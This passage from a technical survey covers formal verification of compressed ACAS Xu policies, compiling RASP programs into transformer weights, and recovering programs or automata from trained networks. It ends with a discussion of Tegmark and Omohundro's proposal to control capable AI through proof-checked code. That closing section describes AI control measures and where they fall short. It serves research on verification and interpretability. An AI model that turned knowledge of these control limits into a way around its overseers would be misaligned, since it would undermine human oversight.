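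The 944 MB table includes a score for every advisory, while the diagrams store only the best advisory. A table of advisories alone would take about 94 MB, and the diagrams are 34 to 52 times smaller than that. Without scores, the diagrams can't average over uncertain positions or combine advice about several intruders, as the original system does. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the best advisory's score would take about 15 more bits per state and make the diagrams much larger.

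The diagrams take up 1.5 million lines of C code, but a machine can check them easily. To test a property, the checker builds a diagram of the states where the property applies and intersects it with the states where the system gives a forbidden advisory. If the intersection is empty, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, each state in it is a counterexample. The method can also check properties that compare inputs. For instance, it proved that the system always gives "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder approaches from behind and is at least 8,500 feet away.

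### Is the table itself safe?

An exact copy has all the table's faults. The dynamic programming behind the table balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, so even an optimal table may accept a small risk. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, aircraft using the table had a near-collision in about one of every 6,800 encounters. The safety-net studies treat the table as the specification and prove that the compressed system follows it, but not that following it prevents collisions.

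One could look for such a proof with the backward method, which needs only the policy's advisory at a finite number of rounded states. A table with nearest-point lookup already works this way. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, but they didn't apply the method to the original table. A proof for that table would also cover every exact copy that uses the same rounding.

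Any such proof would have to restrict how the intruder moves. Bak and Tran note that an intruder can defeat the system if it is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres to hit it, so no table can be safe against every intruder.

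## Compiling programs into transformers and recovering programs from weights

The decision diagrams for ACAS Xu match their tables exactly because a procedure builds them from the tables without training. A compiler can likewise calculate a neural network's weights from a program's code. Imitation instead fits the weights to examples of the program's behaviour, so someone then has to measure or prove how closely the network matches the program. A compiled network doesn't need this comparison if every step of the translation is correct.

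### From RASP code to transformer weights

Most of this work concerns the transformer. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Attention layers move information between positions. Each one computes a score for each pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives a weighted average of the values at the others. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Every layer adds its result to the vectors, where later layers can read it.

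In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the layers of a transformer. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as the feedforward networks do. A "select" operation marks which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions, as attention does.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

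```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr translates the program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of what depends on what. The fraction depends on `is_x` and on the positions, and `is_x` depends on the tokens.
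2. List the values that each variable can take. With at most four tokens, the fraction can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately. A feedforward network computes `is_x`, and an attention head averages it over the selected positions.
4. Assign the pieces to layers. Attention and feedforward layers alternate, starting with attention, so the first attention layer does nothing, the next layer computes `is_x`, and the second attention layer computes the fraction.
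5. Reserve separate entries in the vectors for each variable. This model uses 14 entries, of which 12 encode the input and two hold `is_x` and the fraction.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

### Conditions for the equivalence

RASP assumes hard attention, in which a position attends equally to the selected positions and ignores the rest. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr approximates hard attention by scoring selected positions 100 and the others 0. An unselected position then has about 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a selected one. A marker at the start of the sequence scores 50, so a position that selects nothing attends to the marker. In the example, the marker has about 10⁻²² times the weight of a selected token, which is too small to matter.

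The compiler also needs a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length so that it can list the possible values in step 2. A feedforward network that reads the fraction sorts it into intervals around these values, so a slightly wrong fraction still falls into the right interval. The closest possible fractions are 1/12 apart with four tokens but only about 1/10,000 apart with 100 tokens (1/100 and 1/99), and with no limit on length the gap can be arbitrarily small.

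Tracr compiles operations on categories, such as letters, into exact lookup tables, but it approximates functions of numbers piece by piece. It omits layer normalisation, a step in standard transformers that rescales each vector. It also can't compile every RASP program as written. Lindner and colleagues prove that one attention head generally can't implement two selections joined by "or". They had to rewrite a few programs to compile solutions to all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

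Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, report that the Tracr compiler stops with an error on some valid programs and translates some others incorrectly, so they ran its built-in validator on every program they generated. If the translation is correct, a proof about the program's outputs also covers the network for every input up to the maximum length. If a policy reads its own history, the proof stops applying to the network once the history exceeds that length.

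### C-RASP: exact compilation at any length

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) removes most of these conditions by using a restricted language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can test which token is at a position, count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". To check whether brackets match, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if the final counts are equal and there were no violations.

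Counting requires only uniform attention, which softmax computes exactly because equal scores give equal weights. Attention produces an average, so at position i a count C becomes C/(i + 1), where the extra 1 accounts for the start marker. The network doesn't have to undo this division because both sides of every comparison are divided by the same number. In the string "())(", the counts of opening and closing parentheses at the third symbol are 1 and 2. The network compares 1/4 with 2/4 and marks a violation, so it rejects the string even though the final counts are equal.

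The construction also works with standard layer normalisation. The network stores every value with its negative, so each vector averages zero and normalisation only multiplies it by a positive number. Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program has an equivalent soft-attention transformer for inputs of any length. The transformer needs at most as many blocks as the depth to which the program nests counts, where a block is an attention layer and a feedforward network. The bracket program needs two blocks, because it counts violations that themselves depend on counts.

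But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just below one half are 1/4,096 apart, so two counts that differ by one can round to the same value in strings longer than about 4,000 symbols. C-RASP is also a weak language. Yang and Chiang suspect that it can't match two kinds of brackets at once, or even detect whether two a's are adjacent.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a language that can express any computation and modifies the transformer to use only discrete attention. Its compilers implement programs in that language precisely in the modified transformer.

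### Compressing a compiled network

Tracr's networks are wasteful because each variable has its own entries in the vectors at every layer. Lindner and colleagues compressed these vectors with a single matrix. They trained only that matrix, to match both the original network's output and the result of each of its layers.

The fraction network worked essentially as well with 6 entries per position as with 14. Training mostly kept separate entries for the variables that matter and discarded the entries for letters other than "x". A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers no longer computed the same things. Their similarity to the original layers was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original network stored each number's target position as a category, with one entry per position, and the compressed network seems to store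 it as a single number.

Both results come from tests. Once training has changed the weights, the construction no longer guarantees anything about the outputs, just as nothing is guaranteed by construction for any other distilled student. The sorting network also shows that someone who reads the original code could be wrong about how the compressed network works, even if its outputs are right.

### Decompiling compiled networks

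In the other direction, Yang and Chiang prove that every transformer with fixed-precision numbers and no position encodings has an equivalent C-RASP program, though the program may be too large to be useful. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, point out that such translations usually produce a formula for each entry in the network's vectors, and that single entries often have no clear meaning.

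Thurnherr and Riesen trained a transformer to decompile other transformers' weights into RASP programs. For training data, they generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one with Tracr. On 1,000 new programs, the model reproduced 26% exactly and wrote different code that computed the same function for another 47%. In one case, it wrote "x if x > 0, else 0" where the original took the absolute value, which is equivalent because x is never negative in that program.

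Thurnherr and Riesen treat programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs on 1,000 input sequences, which tests equivalence but does not prove it. Their decompiling model has only learned to decompile the sparse, orderly weights that Tracr produces, whereas ordinary training produces dense weights with no visible structure. The model is about 1,000 times larger than the networks it decompiles, and a person may need a few minutes to work out what a single recovered program does.

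### From recurrent networks to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with networks that had learned their tasks from examples. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and update a hidden state, a vector that serves as memory. MIPS has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task with 100% test accuracy.
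2. Simplify the weights without changing the network's behaviour, for example by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, and round those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and find whole numbers or bits that label them. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. List how each state and input determine the next state and the output, and search for the shortest formulas that fit the list.

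In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits: the current digit of the sum and the carry. With a for the digit, b for the carry and c and d for the next two input digits, MIPS found

new a = b xor c xor d, new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

This is the method taught in school, which the network had learned from examples alone.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding the last few numbers in a list or finding the parity of a string of bits. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. Of the tasks, 13 were solved only by MIPS and 11 only by GPT-4 Turbo. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the score of 32 measures how well MIPS extracts programs from networks, not how well the networks learn. MIPS failed when noise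 put wrong entries in the list of transitions, and when the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most frequent number.

A task counted as solved if the program was 100% accurate in tests. For the binary adder, Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof doesn't cover the network, but the program can replace it.

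### Extracting automata with queries

A finite automaton is a simpler kind of program. It has a fixed number of states, changes state with each symbol it reads, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L*, an algorithm that learns from the answers to two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is whether the network accepts a particular string, which only requires running the network. The answer to an equivalence query is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings and, if not, a string on which they differ.

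Answering an equivalence query exactly is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a simplified version of the network that groups similar hidden states. When the two disagree on a string, they run the network on it. If the automaton was wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the simplified version was wrong, they split one of its groups and compare again.

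Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but the automaton and the network may still differ when the search finds none. In one run, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers and describes exact equivalence queries to a neural network as generally intractable.

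The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. In 36 of 54 experiments with random languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. These networks had up to 500 hidden values per layer, but the languages needed only a few states.

The method was also good at finding errors in the networks, which it can do even when it doesn't extract a trustworthy automaton. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

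### Programs inside ordinarily trained transformers

Huang and colleagues recover programs from small transformers trained in the standard way. They first translate the whole network into a version of RASP that uses softmax. They prove that this translation preserves every output if the network's layer normalisation acts as a fixed linear operation. This was approximately true of most networks that worked on longer inputs than those they were trained on.

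The exact translation can be very long because it has a variable for every path through the network. For finding the most frequent character, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed every part that made little difference to the predictions, which reduced both programs to the same three lines. They also replaced learned matrices with simple named operations where they could.

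Decompilation counted as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. The networks had trained on inputs up to about length 50.

| Tasks | Network worked on longer inputs | Number of tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
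| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The proof covers only the first translation. After pruning, the evidence is a match rate. This measure is strict, since an input counts as a match only if the program and network agree at every scored position. If the inputs were complete runs of a policy, the network could still fail in 10% of them even if the program were proven never to fail.

Some of the recovered programs also aren't fully symbolic. The program for brackets, which can be nested up to four deep, counts opening and closing brackets and passes the counts to a learned function. Huang and colleagues inferred from 11 sample inputs that this function allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are open. Their description is easy to understand, but a prover would have to analyse the learned function itself.

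### The proposal to rewrite AI systems as verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using this kind of extraction to control highly capable AI. They expect the powerful systems that people deploy to be mostly ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. The proposal has four main premises:

1. Neural networks are needed to learn, but not to run what they have learned. Ordinary code could do that just as efficiently.
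2. AI can convert the learned knowledge into code, either by writing it directly or by analysing a network's weights.
3. AI can find the proofs. People don't have to trust the AI that found them, because checking a proof is easy. A verifier for the proof language MetaMath takes 300 lines of Python.
4. Secure hardware can refuse to run code without a valid proof.

People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. In a tiny example of the process, a network learned binary addition, MIPS extracted the code, and Dafny verified it.

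Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate the property, and a powerful adversary may find that sequence. The argument applies to a formal model of the system. A safe system could have a proof too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

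AI has become much better at writing code and proofs since 2023, which strengthens the third premise. The main objections are to the conversion into code and to the specification.

The networks in these extraction studies are tiny. The largest hidden state that MIPS needed had 81 entries, and the transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple program because its training data is so varied, but that it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

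An exact but enormous program would probably be no easier to verify than the network. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification. They also worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers would consider that too late. Having AI write new code for a task avoids the need to decompile a network, but the code may not be able to do everything the network could.

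**Specifications.** The adder's one-line specification is that the output, read as a binary number, equals the sum of the inputs. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements like this, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also cite translation as a task that AI does better than any program people know how to write, but nobody has a formula that is true exactly when a translation is good. A developer could prove that a translation program never opens a network connection, but the proof would not cover the quality of its translations.

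Requirements about the physical world also need a model of the environment. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and says a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised.

**Several programs for one network.** MIPS extracted two programs from a network that adds the last five numbers. They always give the same answer, but only the one produced with the simplification step is readable. It stores the last five inputs and adds them. The other program updates five variables with constants such as 198 and 483, and nothing in its code suggests a sum.

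Conversely, networks that give nearly the same answers can use different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. They then made 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate, and could usually tell from the networks' internal vectors whether two networks used the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work showing that one algorithm can fit several circuits in a network and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

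This ambiguity matters most when two programs match the network in every test but behave differently elsewhere. If the task has a full specification, a developer can choose either program, prove that it meets the specification, and deploy it. Without a full specification, the developer can't tell from tests alone which program behaves correctly on new inputs.
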